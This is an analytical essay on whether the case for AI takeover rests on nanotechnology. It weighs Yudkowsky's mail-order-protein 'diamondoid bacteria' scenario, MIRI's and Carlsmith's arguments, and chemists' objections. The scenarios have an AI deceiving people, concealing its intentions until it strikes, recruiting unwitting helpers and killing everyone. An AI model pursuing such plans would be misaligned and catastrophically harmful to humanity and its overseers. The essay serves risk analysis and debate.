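# Does the case for AI takeover depend on nanotechnology?

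## What does it mean for a takeover argument to depend on nanotechnology?

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain control of the future against human wishes, whether or not anybody dies. People who think a takeover is likely mostly have in mind a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, from physics to persuasion. A superintelligence would start out as software on computers that humans own, supply with power and can switch off, so it would need some way to get from there to control of the world.

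One well-known account of how an AI could take over involves molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of machines, including machines that copy themselves, by placing atoms or molecules precisely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the earliest writers to warn of extinction by AI, made it his standard example in *AGI Ruin* (2022), where microscopic "diamondoid bacteria" spread around the planet and kill everyone. Critics reply that nobody could build such machines, or not soon. If they are right, whether the case for AI takeover fails depends on the role of nanotechnology in the argument and the conclusion the argument is meant to support.

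### The argument in four steps

Most versions of the argument come down to this:

1. People build an AI much more capable than themselves.
2. Its goals conflict with theirs.
3. It can defeat them.
4. It can carry on afterwards.

A longer version shows how much of the argument has nothing to do with machinery. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, reasoned through six premises about the period up to 2070:

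- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as research or military strategy.
- People have strong incentives to build and use them.
- Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that look attractive anyway.
- Some of the flawed systems, once in use, seek power and do enormous damage.
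- The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
- This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

None of the six premises mentions nanotechnology or any weapon. The premises up to and including the one about enormous damage concern how the AI is built and its conflict with people. The phrase about permanent disempowerment covers both humanity's defeat and its aftermath, since an AI that seized power and then broke down would not have disempowered the surviving humans for good.

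In *The Problem* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, divides the danger differently. It argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would have both a motive to disempower or kill people and the ability to do so. The motive comes mainly from the usefulness of matter and energy for almost any goal, and from the risk that humans could build a second AI with different goals. In discussing motive, MIRI also says that waste and heat from self-replicating machinery could make the Earth uninhabitable within months, but it doesn't specify the machinery's size, and the motives of resources and rivalry don't depend on such machinery.

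MIRI brings up very small machines when it discusses what a superintelligence could do. As a lower bound, it suggests picturing a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, and so get through about two hundred years of scientific work a week. MIRI concedes that such a nation would not necessarily develop technology ten thousand times faster, because tests take time however fast the tester thinks. It answers that the AI would plan carefully and test little, as designers of space probes do. The AI would also favour small-scale machinery or, as a biological alternative, engineered microorganisms, because small things can run experiments, build and attack far faster than anything on a human scale.

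An AI that defeated humanity would also have to keep itself running afterwards. Its computers would need electricity and replacement chips, and humans do much of the mining, manufacturing and repair that supplies both. An AI with industrial self-sufficiency could maintain and replace its power supply, chips and machines without human workers. Nanotechnology could help with this as well as with defeating humanity, because a device that builds copies of itself, and most other things, from simple raw materials would provide much of what the AI needs. Rejecting nanotechnology altogether still leaves open whether people will build a superintelligence and whether its goals will conflict with theirs.

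### Molecular nanotechnology, self-replication and diamondoid

The computational physicist who writes as titotal (2023) explains in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* that in ordinary chemistry, reactive substances in a liquid or gas bump into each other at random until they react. Molecular nanotechnology would instead use tools to put atoms in chosen positions. The engineer Eric Drexler set out the technical case in *Nanosystems* (1992). The Nanofactory Collaboration, a loose network of researchers that grew out of work by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle from 2000 on, describes the basic operation, mechanosynthesis, as a cycle in which a tool approaches the surface of a workpiece, adds or removes one or more atoms, withdraws, recharges and returns. Repeating this cycle would build a part with every atom in its intended position. Other tools would then assemble parts into components and components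 into machines, on millions of tiny parallel production lines. The proposed result is a nanofactory, possibly small enough for a desktop, that would use electricity and cooling to make finished goods from simple hydrocarbons such as propane or acetylene.

Those goods could include another nanofactory, because the Collaboration's design uses the same kind of components that the nanofactory would make. This is self-replication, and the exponential growth it allows is much of the reason nanotechnology features in the takeover debate. If every machine copies itself once per round, one machine becomes $2^n$ machines after $n$ rounds. Starting from a machine that weighs a trillionth of a gram, roughly as much as a bacterium, fifty doublings produce about a kilogram of machines, and ten more produce about a tonne. The doubling time is the time a stock of robots, factories or organisms takes to double.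 If it were one hour (an illustration, not an estimate), growing from one machine to a tonne would take two and a half days, provided that raw materials and energy kept up. Bacteria also copy themselves, so writers on the subject usually mean something more specific by "nanobots". The blogger bhauth, in *Grey goo is unlikely*, reserves the word for self-replicating microscopic machines that differ from all biological life in some basic mechanism that makes them superior.

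"Diamondoid" has two meanings. Chemists use it for a family of hydrocarbon molecules with cage-shaped skeletons, the smallest being adamantane. In the debate over AI, it has the Nanofactory Collaboration's looser meaning of diamond itself or any similar stiff solid with a dense, three-dimensional network of strong bonds. This includes carbon nanotubes, silicon carbide and sapphire, none of which a chemist would call a diamondoid. The meanings are related, since Merkle describes adamantane in *Molecular building blocks and development strategies for molecular nanotechnology* as basically a small piece of diamond. Proponents want stiffness because atoms vibrate at ordinary temperatures, and a floppy tool would drift off its target. Drexler gives thermal vibration as a reason for preferring diamondoid structures in *Design of Diamondoid Nanomachines*. "Diamondoid bacteria" would be bacterium-like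 machines made of such a material, not living cells.

### What an example can do for an argument

An example can be a necessary premise. Suppose someone says that the post will reach the island tonight because the ferry is running, and the ferry is the only way across. If the ferry stops, the post won't arrive, and the claim is false however it is worded.

A lower-bound example, by contrast, is a scenario offered to show a minimum for what a superintelligence could do, not to predict what it would do. Suppose someone says, "She can afford the deposit, since her savings account alone would cover it." If the account turns out to be empty, the conclusion may still be true, because she may own shares she could sell. But the speaker now has to show that she has the shares.

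An argument can also mention something merely as an illustration. Suppose someone says, "Something expensive always goes wrong in your first year in an old house, like the roof." A surveyor who finds the roof sound hardly weakens this claim, because it rests on experience with many old houses and the roof was only an example.

Let $C$ be some conclusion about takeover and $N$ the claim that a superintelligence could build molecular nanotechnology. We can then compare the probability of $C$ with nanotechnology, $P(C \mid N)$, and without it, $P(C \mid \text{not } N)$. If nanotechnology is a necessary premise, $P(C \mid \text{not } N)$ is zero. If it is only an illustration, the two probabilities are nearly equal. If it is a lower-bound example, $P(C \mid N)$ is high, but the example doesn't establish whether $P(C \mid \text{not } N)$ is. Whoever offered the example presumably thinks it is,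 but needs other grounds. A premise is load-bearing if removing it makes the conclusion fail or become less likely, and the gap between the two probabilities measures how load-bearing it is.

Nanotechnology's role can also vary from one believer to the next. People who already thought a much smarter opponent would win somehow will treat the diamondoid machines as an illustration. But if someone couldn't believe that software could defeat humanity until they heard about these machines, their belief depends on them, whatever the author intended.

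### Four conclusions of rising strength

"AI takeover is a real danger" can mean several things, and nanotechnology can be load-bearing for one of them and idle for another. In rising order of strength:

1. AI could take control eventually.
2. It could kill everyone.
3. It could do so soon after becoming capable.
4. It could do so with no warning.

Writers stop at different points on this list. Carlsmith argues for permanent loss of control, which need not involve mass death, and he puts less weight than some on a very rapid jump in capabilities or on one actor coming to dominate the world. In 2021 he put the probability that all his premises hold at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. MIRI expects human extinction, and reports that its research leadership would put the chance above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. It also expects a superintelligence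 to gain a decisive advantage very quickly and to hide its intentions until it can strike. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* goes furthest, describing a scenario in which everybody on Earth falls over dead "within the same second".

A pessimist about AI doesn't have to accept all of the stronger claims. In *Why Would AI "Aim" to Defeat Humanity?*, Holden Karnofsky thinks some warning signs would probably appear, but argues that disaster could follow anyway because the signs could be ambiguous and companies would be in a hurry. A commenter on *The Problem* objected that MIRI's overall case relies on very fast progress. The commenter thought that if people had three years to work with near-human AIs, it would be far more complicated to judge whether takeover is likely, but that a weaker message, that AI poses very large risks and survival is uncertain, would have drawn less criticism.

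Eventual control is the easiest of the four to defend without nanotechnology. It sets no deadline, so a slow substitute route would work as well as a fast one. A substitute route is a way to take over without molecular nanotechnology, such as using pathogens, robots or human helpers. MIRI rightly adds that a superintelligence could prepare many approaches at once and would need only one to work. How much this helps depends on whether the approaches fail independently. Suppose three substitute routes each have a 30% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 66%. If all three depend on the same slow experiments or the same supply of chips, they have a shared bottleneck, which is a physical or logistical limit that holds back several routes at once. They may then succeed or fail together, in which case the chance stays at 30%.

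Killing everyone is harder than taking control, because it requires a way to reach people on remote islands and in sealed shelters. An AI that won over governments and armies might rule the world without being able to do that, whereas self-copying airborne machines would be designed for it. An argument that AI would kill everyone therefore depends on nanotechnology unless some substitute has a similar reach.

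For the claim that it could happen soon, the quantity that matters is the takeover lag, the time between an AI becoming able to plan a takeover and being physically able to complete one. A crude model of a takeover that relies on building up a stock of machines is

$$L = t_0 + T \log_2 \frac{M}{m}$$

where $t_0$ is the time needed to design and build the first working machines, $T$ is the doubling time, $m$ the starting stock and $M$ the stock that the takeover requires. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings. With a doubling time of an hour that takes about ten hours, and with a doubling time of a year it takes a decade. Without nanotechnology, then, eventual control could remain as likely as before while the claim about speed fell apart. The model also shows a limit on what nanotechnology can contribute, since fast copying shortens only the second term: if the first nanofactory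 took thirty years of experiments, its offspring would arrive quickly but late.

An AI would have to prepare unseen to strike without warning. Microscopic replicators are well suited to this, and MIRI's remark that they could go from undetectable to ubiquitous in a small number of doublings applies to biological agents as well as machines. But an industry of robots and chip plants large enough to run without people would be visible in satellite pictures and electricity demand years ahead, though the people profiting from it might not see it as a warning.

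## What work does nanotechnology do in Yudkowsky's argument?

Yudkowsky introduces the diamondoid bacteria in the second numbered point of *AGI Ruin*, but he opens the point with a general claim that involves no particular technology. He says that a sufficiently capable mind, given a moderately good channel for affecting the world, such as internet access, would easily "bootstrap to overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". An AI with overpowering capabilities can defeat humanity, and one that doesn't depend on human infrastructure can carry on afterwards, so his claim covers the last two steps of the takeover argument.

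Nanotechnology then comes in as the example that Yudkowsky says he usually uses. It runs like this:

1. The AI gets access to the internet.
2. It emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order and post them back.
3. It bribes or persuades somebody, who has no idea that an AI is involved, to mix the proteins in a beaker.
4. The proteins form a first-stage nanofactory.
5. The nanofactory builds the actual nanomachinery.
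6. The nanomachinery builds diamondoid bacteria, which copy themselves using sunlight and the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air.
7. The bacteria spread through the atmosphere, perhaps by joining up into tiny rockets or jets that ride the jet stream.
8. They get into people's bloodstreams, hide, and strike on a timer.

Nearly all of the new science lies between the beaker of proteins and the bacteria, and Yudkowsky covers it in a couple of clauses. He doesn't explain how a mixture of proteins would become a factory, or how machinery made of protein would start building in a much stiffer material. The general claim also requires that the AI could keep its own computers running afterwards. The story ends once everybody is dead, so readers have to infer that machines like these would let it do so.

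Yudkowsky does address one scientific difficulty. He remarks that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold without planet-sized supercomputers, but have gone quieter since AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. That is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that a problem must be hard for an AI because people found it hard. But the AI in his story would also have to invent new proteins that assemble themselves into a working factory when a stranger mixes them together.

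### The example as a lower bound

Yudkowsky calls the story his "lower-bound model" of how a powerful intelligence would kill everyone. He applies the term "lower bound" to nanotechnology as well as to the AI.

Yudkowsky argues that detailed analysis has already established the least that nanotechnology could do, and that this is enough for his argument. He and Nate Soares explain the method in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) contains designs for computers made of sliding diamond rods. He didn't think these were the best possible computers, but at the time they were easier to analyse than electronic ones. Four years later, Drexler and Merkle analysed a more advanced design and calculated that it would give off ten thousand times less heat per operation, though they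 made less cautious assumptions. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't need the more advanced design if the rod computers are good enough.

For the AI, the reasoning is that a human thought of this plan, so a much better planner should be able to do at least as well. Write $p(x)$ for the probability that plan $x$ succeeds. Then

$$\max_x p(x) \ge p(\text{nanotechnology})$$

provided that the AI can tell good plans from bad ones. If the nanotechnology plan has a 95% chance of working, the AI's best plan has at least a 95% chance. If the nanotechnology plan has a 1% chance, the inequality is still true, but all we learn from it is that the AI's best plan has at least a 1% chance. An unsound bound therefore doesn't refute the general claim, but it leaves the claim in need of other support.

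Calculations like Drexler's concern finished machines and don't show that a particular builder could make them in time. For the inequality to be useful, an AI must also be able to get to those machines from where it starts, with mail-order proteins and a hired helper, before anybody stops it. When Yudkowsky defended nanotechnology in a comment thread under a post by Drexler, one critic accepted that he could discuss roadmaps for building it but said he kept leaving out the intermediate steps and the large amount of labour, probably robotic, that they would take. The critic added that the published literature is a jumble of results from different laboratories with different equipment, so a superintelligence could list every theory consistent with such weak data and still need more experiments to know which one was true. titotal later examined the experimental side in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*.

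Treating the story as a forecast and multiplying the odds of its steps would understate the AI's chances, because Yudkowsky assumes an AI with many alternative methods. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the eight steps has an independent 90% chance of working. The whole plan then works $0.9^8$ of the time, or about 43%. If the AI has a second method for every step, equally good and failing independently of the first, each step has a 99% chance and the plan works about 92% of the time. A critic therefore has to find a step that has no substitute, and the jump from protein to diamondoid machinery looks like the best candidate.

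If the bound is unsound, the consequences depend on how it fails. If nobody can ever build such machines, the example is worthless and the argument needs another route to takeover. If they are possible but slow to develop, an AI could still use them to take control eventually, though not soon and probably not in secret. The plan could fail even if the chemistry works. Another critic of Yudkowsky expects nanotechnology to arrive gradually and spread across society, so that people would have defences by the time any AI could mount such an attack. A defender answered that nobody has a theory of how quickly AI abilities grow with investment, so nobody can rule out a sudden jump that outpaces the defences. That disagreement is about the pace of AI progress, so evidence about chemistry wouldn't settle it.

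### The example before 2022

The story is more than fifteen years older than *AGI Ruin*. A version of it appears in Yudkowsky's August 2006 draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter later published in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky 2008). In that version, the AI first solves protein folding well enough to design proteins for particular jobs in a complicated chemical process. It then emails the DNA sequences to online laboratories, and simple protein machinery leads to molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky guessed that this might take a week once the AI could solve the folding problem. He was imagining an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person, so a week would amount to more than nineteen thousand years of thought.

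In that chapter he explains the purpose of the example much more explicitly than in 2022. He writes that an AI would want "rapid infrastructure", meaning a way to manipulate the world quickly and on a large scale. Molecular nanotechnology fits because its basic operations are fast and because atoms are a ready supply of identical, precise parts from which it can copy itself. He repeatedly writes of nanotechnology "or other rapid infrastructure" and says the scenario is only one he happened to think of. He compares the AI to a hacker who chains several minor weaknesses together to take over a computer, and who tries another path if one is blocked.

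So the general claim was separate from the example of nanotechnology from early on, but the requirement of speed rules out many substitutes. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI with rapid infrastructure wouldn't need robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure. These are slower, so an AI that had to rely on them would give people more time to respond. He also used the speed of nanotechnology to argue for a first-mover effect, in which the future depends mainly on whichever mind first crosses some threshold of intelligence. He concluded that the first such AI has to be safe, since people may not get to correct it with a second. With slow infrastructure, the first AI might still win, but its rivals would have time to catch up.

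He also gave a reason for assuming enormous power that doesn't depend on whether nanotechnology is feasible. He argued that engineers who want a safe AI should assume it could do anything, because a design that would hurt people if the AI had unlimited power is a bad design even if its power is limited. This is a sensible assumption for designing an AI, but it isn't evidence of what an AI could really do, which someone estimating the chance of takeover needs to know.

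The philosopher Nick Bostrom retold the mail-order DNA story in *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought it to many more readers. By then Yudkowsky had used it again in *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* (2013), where an imaginary questioner asks how poor people would fare if corporations owned superintelligences. Yudkowsky replies that a superintelligence would look for the fastest route to power in the physical world instead of sitting in a bank's basement trading shares for its owners. It would order proteins by post and mix them into an artificial ribosome controlled by sound. (A ribosome is the part of a cell that builds proteins from genetic instructions.) After two more stages it would have diamondoid nanotechnology and no further need for money or customers. He treats anything more advanced as overkill.

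In these older versions, people die mostly because the AI has a use for the atoms they are made of. The AI gets its infrastructure first, and humanity's death is a by-product. *AGI Ruin* changes the order. The bacteria hide in human bodies and kill on a timer, and Yudkowsky doesn't describe the infrastructure. The later story is more frightening and makes it easier to see why nobody would fight back. But it draws attention to the killing, when the general claim is as much about the AI's independence from human industry.

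In *For FAI*, a discussion thread from about 2013 (FAI stands for "friendly AI"), sympathetic readers debated whether molecular nanotechnology was the best example to use. One commenter had always read Yudkowsky as meaning only that an AI would invent some powerful technology or use an existing one in a new way. The commenter thought there were a dozen such possibilities, so the chance that at least one would work was high. On this reading, nanotechnology is a placeholder for any technology beyond our own. But that chance would be much lower if the possibilities shared a bottleneck, and the placeholder reading doesn't fit everything Yudkowsky has done with the example since.

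### Nanotechnology as a measure of capability

Elsewhere in *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky uses the ability to build nanotechnology as a marker of how capable an AI is. He does this in a separate part of his case, which explains why alignment (giving an AI goals that don't lead it to kill us) is so hard. People who discuss only the diamondoid bacteria tend to miss this use.

In point 3 he argues that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try". Engineers normally learn from failures. But once an AI is capable enough to kill everyone, a failure leaves nobody to learn from it. To show what "capable enough" means, he lists several kinds of system:

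- one that could build a nanosystem and has permission to build it;
- one that could build a nanosystem, get onto the internet without permission and pay a person to put the ingredients together;
- one that could get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the machines it can hack;
- one that could treat humans as "manipulable machinery" and has any two-way contact with them;
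- one that could improve itself until it could do what the second or fourth can do.

Nanotechnology defines the first two, but the systems that hack computers or manipulate people would be on the list without it. So Yudkowsky already had other thresholds for lethal ability in 2022, though he didn't work out any of them in as much detail as the beaker scenario.

In point 6 he argues that a useful AI would have to enable a pivotal act, a single action large enough to stop anyone else from building an unaligned AI that destroys the world. He expects that about two years after the first developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, so a careful developer who builds a safe but weak AI only postpones the disaster. His example of a pivotal act is using nanomachines to "burn all GPUs", the chips used to train and run AI systems. He doesn't recommend this. He calls it a mild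 overestimate of the power a pivotal act would require, and he picked it partly because he could disown it when people objected.

Yudkowsky's argument about difficulty compares two levels of capability. Let $D$ be the level at which an AI with the wrong goals could kill everyone, and $U$ the level at which an AI could carry out a pivotal act, such as burning all the GPUs. If $U$ were lower than $D$, people could build an AI between the two levels, which could carry out the pivotal act but couldn't kill everyone. Yudkowsky holds that $U \ge D$, so any AI capable of a pivotal act could also kill everyone if its goals were wrong. His reason is that a system that could burn all the GPUs could build nanotechnology, and a system that could build nanotechnology could kill everyone.

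In point 11, Yudkowsky uses nanotechnology to rule out relying on an AI that can only do tasks like those it was trained on. Developers train AI systems by letting them try and fail an enormous number of times, but a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology would be too expensive. The AI must learn on cheaper tasks and apply its skill to a very different one. Its good behaviour must also carry over, without any practice on the new task.

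If nanotechnology is out of reach, $D$ may rise, because an AI would have to keep people alive until it had the factories and robots to survive without them. Researchers would then have longer to study powerful systems that could do great harm but couldn't kill everyone, and some of their mistakes would be recoverable. That would weaken the case that alignment has to work the first time. But $U$ may rise too, because a developer couldn't use nanomachines to destroy the GPUs. If both rise together, Yudkowsky's conclusion still holds without nanotechnology. If an AI could kill everyone with a pathogen and survive afterwards, $D$ might hardly rise while $U$ rose, which would leave people worse off than in his version.

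Some of his reasoning here doesn't need nanotechnology. He argues in point 7 that stopping every other AI project in the world takes a great deal of power, and that a system with that much power can't be safe merely by being weak. He adds that nobody has named a pivotal act that a weak AI could perform. Point 11 needs only a task that is hard, unfamiliar and expensive to practise, and plenty of large engineering projects would qualify. The GPU example is the main link between $U$ and $D$, because the same nanomachines would do the rescuing and the killing. Without them, the argument would need a comparison of the best available rescue with the best available attack, which Yudkowsky doesn't make in *AGI Ruin*.

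### How confident he was, and why

In the thread under Drexler's post, Yudkowsky relied on nanotechnology even more heavily. He said that a developer forced to attempt a pivotal act should try a single AI that thinks only about nanotechnology and one application of it, and in particular not about minds, human or artificial. Its builders would try to make it corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or switch it off. They would also fit an alarm that went off if it started to think about minds at all, since an AI that reasons about its programmers is on the way to deceiving them. He thought this design would probably fail, but that it was safer than setting several AIs to spy on one another.

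One reader had assumed that "nanotech" stood for whatever advanced technology an AI might come up with, which seemed reasonable, and was surprised to find it in a specific plan, where it seemed to involve many unstated assumptions. The reader asked how Yudkowsky knew that this kind of nanotechnology was physically possible, or that an AI could design what a pivotal act needs without thinking about minds. The reader was right that the plan can't treat nanotechnology as a placeholder, because the plan is attractive only if the problem is about atoms. If a pivotal act instead required persuasion or politics, the AI would have to think about people constantly, and the alarm would ring all the time.

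Yudkowsky wrote of nanotechnology that "we basically know it's possible", citing existing biology, known physics and advance design work. Folded proteins hold their shape mainly through weak attractions. Engineers could instead use strong covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, to make things that Yudkowsky described as "to bacteria as airplanes to birds". He thought people who hadn't grown up reading Drexler's books needed an introduction to this work.

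These are decent grounds for believing that machines better than bacteria can exist, but they bear much less on how an AI would make the first one. They also don't show that such machines could find every GPU on Earth, which looks harder than killing people indiscriminately. One reader pointed out that mindless self-copying goo seems plausible, while goo that seeks out computer processors might be a separate and harder problem. Yudkowsky had already conceded part of this in *AGI Ruin*, where he says that nanomachines hunting for GPUs would have to work in an incredibly complicated environment and would be needlessly difficult to align.

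### What changed in 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares still think nanotechnology is achievable. Their supplement defends it at greater length than *AGI Ruin* does, starting with examples from living things. Algae are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can double in number in less than a day. Ribosomes already build an enormous range of structures from coded instructions, including some, such as bone, that they make indirectly through proteins.

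They then argue that biology is far from the physical limits. Evolution can only modify what already exists, in small steps that must each be useful, so it can't easily reach a design that works only when complete. It also favoured proteins because weakly bound molecules are easy to vary. The forces that fold a protein are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond, and perhaps hundreds or thousands of times weaker. An engineer isn't limited in either way. On Drexler's cautious figures, artificial replicators could double every hour and join together to build large structures such as power plants. This would give the AI a way to keep going, which the 2022 story lacked.

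It is hard to find a true lower bound on how long replicators would need to overrun the Earth. Robert Freitas, of the Nanofactory Collaboration, calculated that replicators living on sunlight and air could black out the sky in less than three days while consuming the biosphere. Yudkowsky and Soares note that he combined assumptions that err in opposite directions, so his figure is neither a clear minimum nor a clear maximum. They suggest that the true limit could be three hours or thirty days but is almost surely not three years. These figures all assume that the replicators already exist. Yudkowsky and Soares offer only a best guess about how long inventing them would take, and most of their disagreement with critics is about this guess. They think the problem is mostly one of thinking and that the testing phase needn't be very long.

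They now rely on it less. They write that the guess "isn't critical" to the book's argument, because humanity would lose to a superintelligence even if no technology could give it an immediate win. They left the analysis out of the book itself and deliberately gave the AI in its takeover story no general ability to build things atom by atom. Molecular machines appear later, in the ninth chapter, where the superintelligence pushes its technology towards the limits of physics. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, also in the supplement, they list artificial ribosomes and tiny molecular machines among that chapter's speculative technologies and say that it doesn't matter how close to those limits an AI could get.

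Yudkowsky once used nanotechnology as his standard example of how an AI could take control, but he now treats it as optional. He always allowed for other routes, but in 2008 and 2022 he mentioned them only as possibilities. By 2025, he and Soares had described one at length. They still make the stronger claims that nanotechnology supports. They say that a superintelligence will probably have an utterly overwhelming technological advantage, and that an AI with nanotechnology and a lead of mere months could plausibly destroy all its competitors. A lead of months is enough in that scenario because the replicators double every hour.

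## What did the dispute over "diamondoid bacteria" show?

The phrase "diamondoid bacteria" is newer than the idea. In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal traced its first appearance online to a tweet by Yudkowsky on 15 September 2021, about nine months before *AGI Ruin*, and did not find it in the scientific literature. Freitas had already judged airborne, solar-powered replicators of this kind very difficult but theoretically possible. But Yudkowsky's name for them sounded like an established scientific term, so people who looked it up and found nothing might conclude that he had invented the science too. Émile Torres, a well-known critic of people who worry about extinction from AI, cited it as a reason to dismiss the whole subject.

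The argument over whether anyone could build such machines took place mostly in 2023, on two discussion forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum.

### Objections from chemistry

In April 2023 bhauth published *Grey goo is unlikely*. "Grey goo" is an old name for tiny self-copying machines that eat everything. bhauth considers the ways such machines might outperform living cells and argues that each one either can't work at that scale or is something cells already do.

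Because diamond is so stable, bhauth argues, a tool that adds carbon to it at ordinary temperatures has to start from very energetic ingredients. These react with almost anything they touch, so the work needs a high vacuum. But a cell-sized machine has to keep bringing in raw materials, and gas would leak in with them. Microscopic pumps, if they could work at all, would use too much energy for the machine to compete with ordinary life. Filling the machine with water would stop its parts from clumping together but ruin the chemistry. There is also no known way to remove carbon atoms from diamond at low temperature, so bhauth asks how a machine with a diamond shell would open up to reproduce.

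bhauth also doubts that molecular arms would be much use. A 3D printer has sensors that track its nozzle, and nobody has a position sensor the size of a protein. Cells manage with enzymes, proteins that speed up particular reactions by gripping their target, changing shape and letting go. If a nanomachine needs enzymes too, it needs ribosomes to make them, and then the arms do little except build more arms.

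One reader replied that bhauth had considered the fixes one at a time, when a designer could change several things at once. For example, a machine could run on electricity or mechanical power, which crosses the wall of a vacuum chamber more easily than fuel molecules do. The reader also suggested leaving the multiplying to engineered organisms and using stiff machinery only to make things that organisms can't. The bacterium *E. coli* can double in twenty minutes, which is hard to beat. bhauth's case is strongest against machines that outdo life at everything, but a weapon could copy itself more slowly than bacteria and still be deadly if people had no defence against it.

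bhauth didn't claim that people are safe from AI, and allowed that a superintelligence might have plausible ways to take over societies or kill most of humanity. But bhauth had little patience with the suggestion that it might find a way to make nanobots that nobody has thought of, and asked what would happen if it found a way to travel faster than light. That is a fair answer only if the obstacles are about as firm as the speed of light. Some of them, such as the energy cost of a microscopic pump, look more like engineering estimates.

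### Attempts to place carbon atoms on diamond

titotal took a different approach in September 2023 and looked at what had happened when people tried. The Nanofactory Collaboration had planned to place atoms on diamond, then build complex structures, then run many tools in parallel, and finally build a nanofactory. It expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have nanofactories on the market by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, all of its publications were theoretical or computational.

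titotal picked one simulation paper as representative. Its task was to put a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and take the tool away. A tool can't grip a pair of atoms by friction, so it has to bond to them and then break the bond at the right moment. titotal compares this to laying bricks with a hand glued to each brick. The simulated tool was a small diamondoid cage that held the carbon pair with two atoms of either germanium or silicon.

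Lowering the pair onto the surface released about 3 electronvolts, so that step would happen readily. Pulling the tool away and leaving the pair behind required overcoming a barrier of about 5 electronvolts. A mechanical pull can supply that much energy, but tearing the pair back off the surface took less. In simulations of the atoms' motion, the germanium tool failed to deposit its carbon pair in four of five runs, and the silicon tool failed every time. A factory would also have to keep the tools apart, because two could fuse if their carbon pairs met, and one could be spoiled by pulling hydrogen off its neighbour.

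The best-known figure in the dispute, four failures in five runs, is weak evidence. Five runs is a small sample, and a later paper claimed that the germanium tool placed the pair every time in a more advanced simulation. titotal found this odd, since the atoms would end up in the higher-energy state on every run, but admitted to not knowing enough about how such simulations handle mechanical force to judge. One commenter suggested that this could happen because the outcome at ordinary temperatures depends on free energy. Free energy also takes account of the atoms' vibrations, so a state with higher energy can have lower free energy.

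The experiments are more informative. The Collaboration had a single experimental team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. Moriarty had written a detailed critique of Drexler's kind of nanotechnology in a 2004 debate, and joined the project after corresponding with its researchers. He told titotal that his team started work on diamond in 2008 and dropped it after ten months, having produced only a few blurry images. The images came from an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by moving an extremely fine tip across it. Researchers need sharp images to tell whether an atom has landed where it should.

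Much of the trouble came from the tip. The end of it often loses its shape, and on silicon a researcher can repair it with a voltage pulse or by pressing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Clean, flat diamond surfaces were also hard to prepare, whereas silicon needs little more than heating to about 1,200°C and cooling. The team did much better after moving to silicon, where it made a tiny switch that it could flip by mechanical force, but it never deposited carbon on diamond. titotal found almost nothing published on the subject after 2013, though one commenter knew of at least two private companies that were still pursuing molecular nanotechnology.

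Moriarty thought the scenario in *AGI Ruin* was a very long way off. He said nobody had used a scanning probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure in the thirty-three years since IBM researchers used one to spell the company's initials in xenon atoms. titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least sixty years away at the current rate of research, if they ever came, and pointed out that enthusiasts had been far too optimistic before. In 1999, for example, Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology by 2010.

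The sixty-year figure should be treated cautiously because the "current rate" was close to zero. One team spent ten months on diamond, and the Collaboration had far less money than it wanted. With so little work done, it's hard to tell whether the problem is nearly impossible or just neglected. The Nottingham work does show the kind of obstacle involved. Nobody working through calculations about carbon pairs would have guessed that the project would stall over repairing a microscope tip. An AI that planned everything in advance would have to foresee dozens of problems like that or discover them in a laboratory.

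titotal also set limits on the argument. The assessment of AI covered roughly the next decade and assumed no intelligence explosion, meaning a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. Within those limits, titotal expected AI to speed up some of the calculations and some of the microscope work, while people still had to order parts, prepare samples and find out what had gone wrong with the last experiment. On more advanced AI, titotal offered only a tentative guess that experiments would still hold it back.

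### Would the same obstacles stop a superintelligence?

Most of the replies were about questions outside those limits. Replying to *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that ordinary human science probably wouldn't produce nanofactories in our lifetimes, but asked whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years. If they needed ten years or longer, he thought, they'd probably have better ways of taking over. The difficulty of the work for a handful of human researchers doesn't settle his question, just as a nineteenth-century engineer's failure to design an aeroplane didn't show that flight was impossible.

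Kokotajlo then gave about an 80% chance that a self-copying, general-purpose nanofactory made of diamondoid is possible even in principle. titotal put the chance between 0 and 10%, because every step of a long process has to work and simulations had already found tools that stick together. With all materials allowed, both estimates rose to about 95%, but Kokotajlo meant something dramatically more capable and programmable than ordinary life, while titotal meant something more impressive than bacteria and viruses and had no idea how much more impressive it could get.

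Kokotajlo, the leading defender in the thread, also gave "something like 50%" for people eventually seeing some very powerful nanofactory-like technology, but only about 5% for its being made of diamondoid. He called these wild guesses, but he did expect something easier to be used instead of Yudkowsky's particular material.

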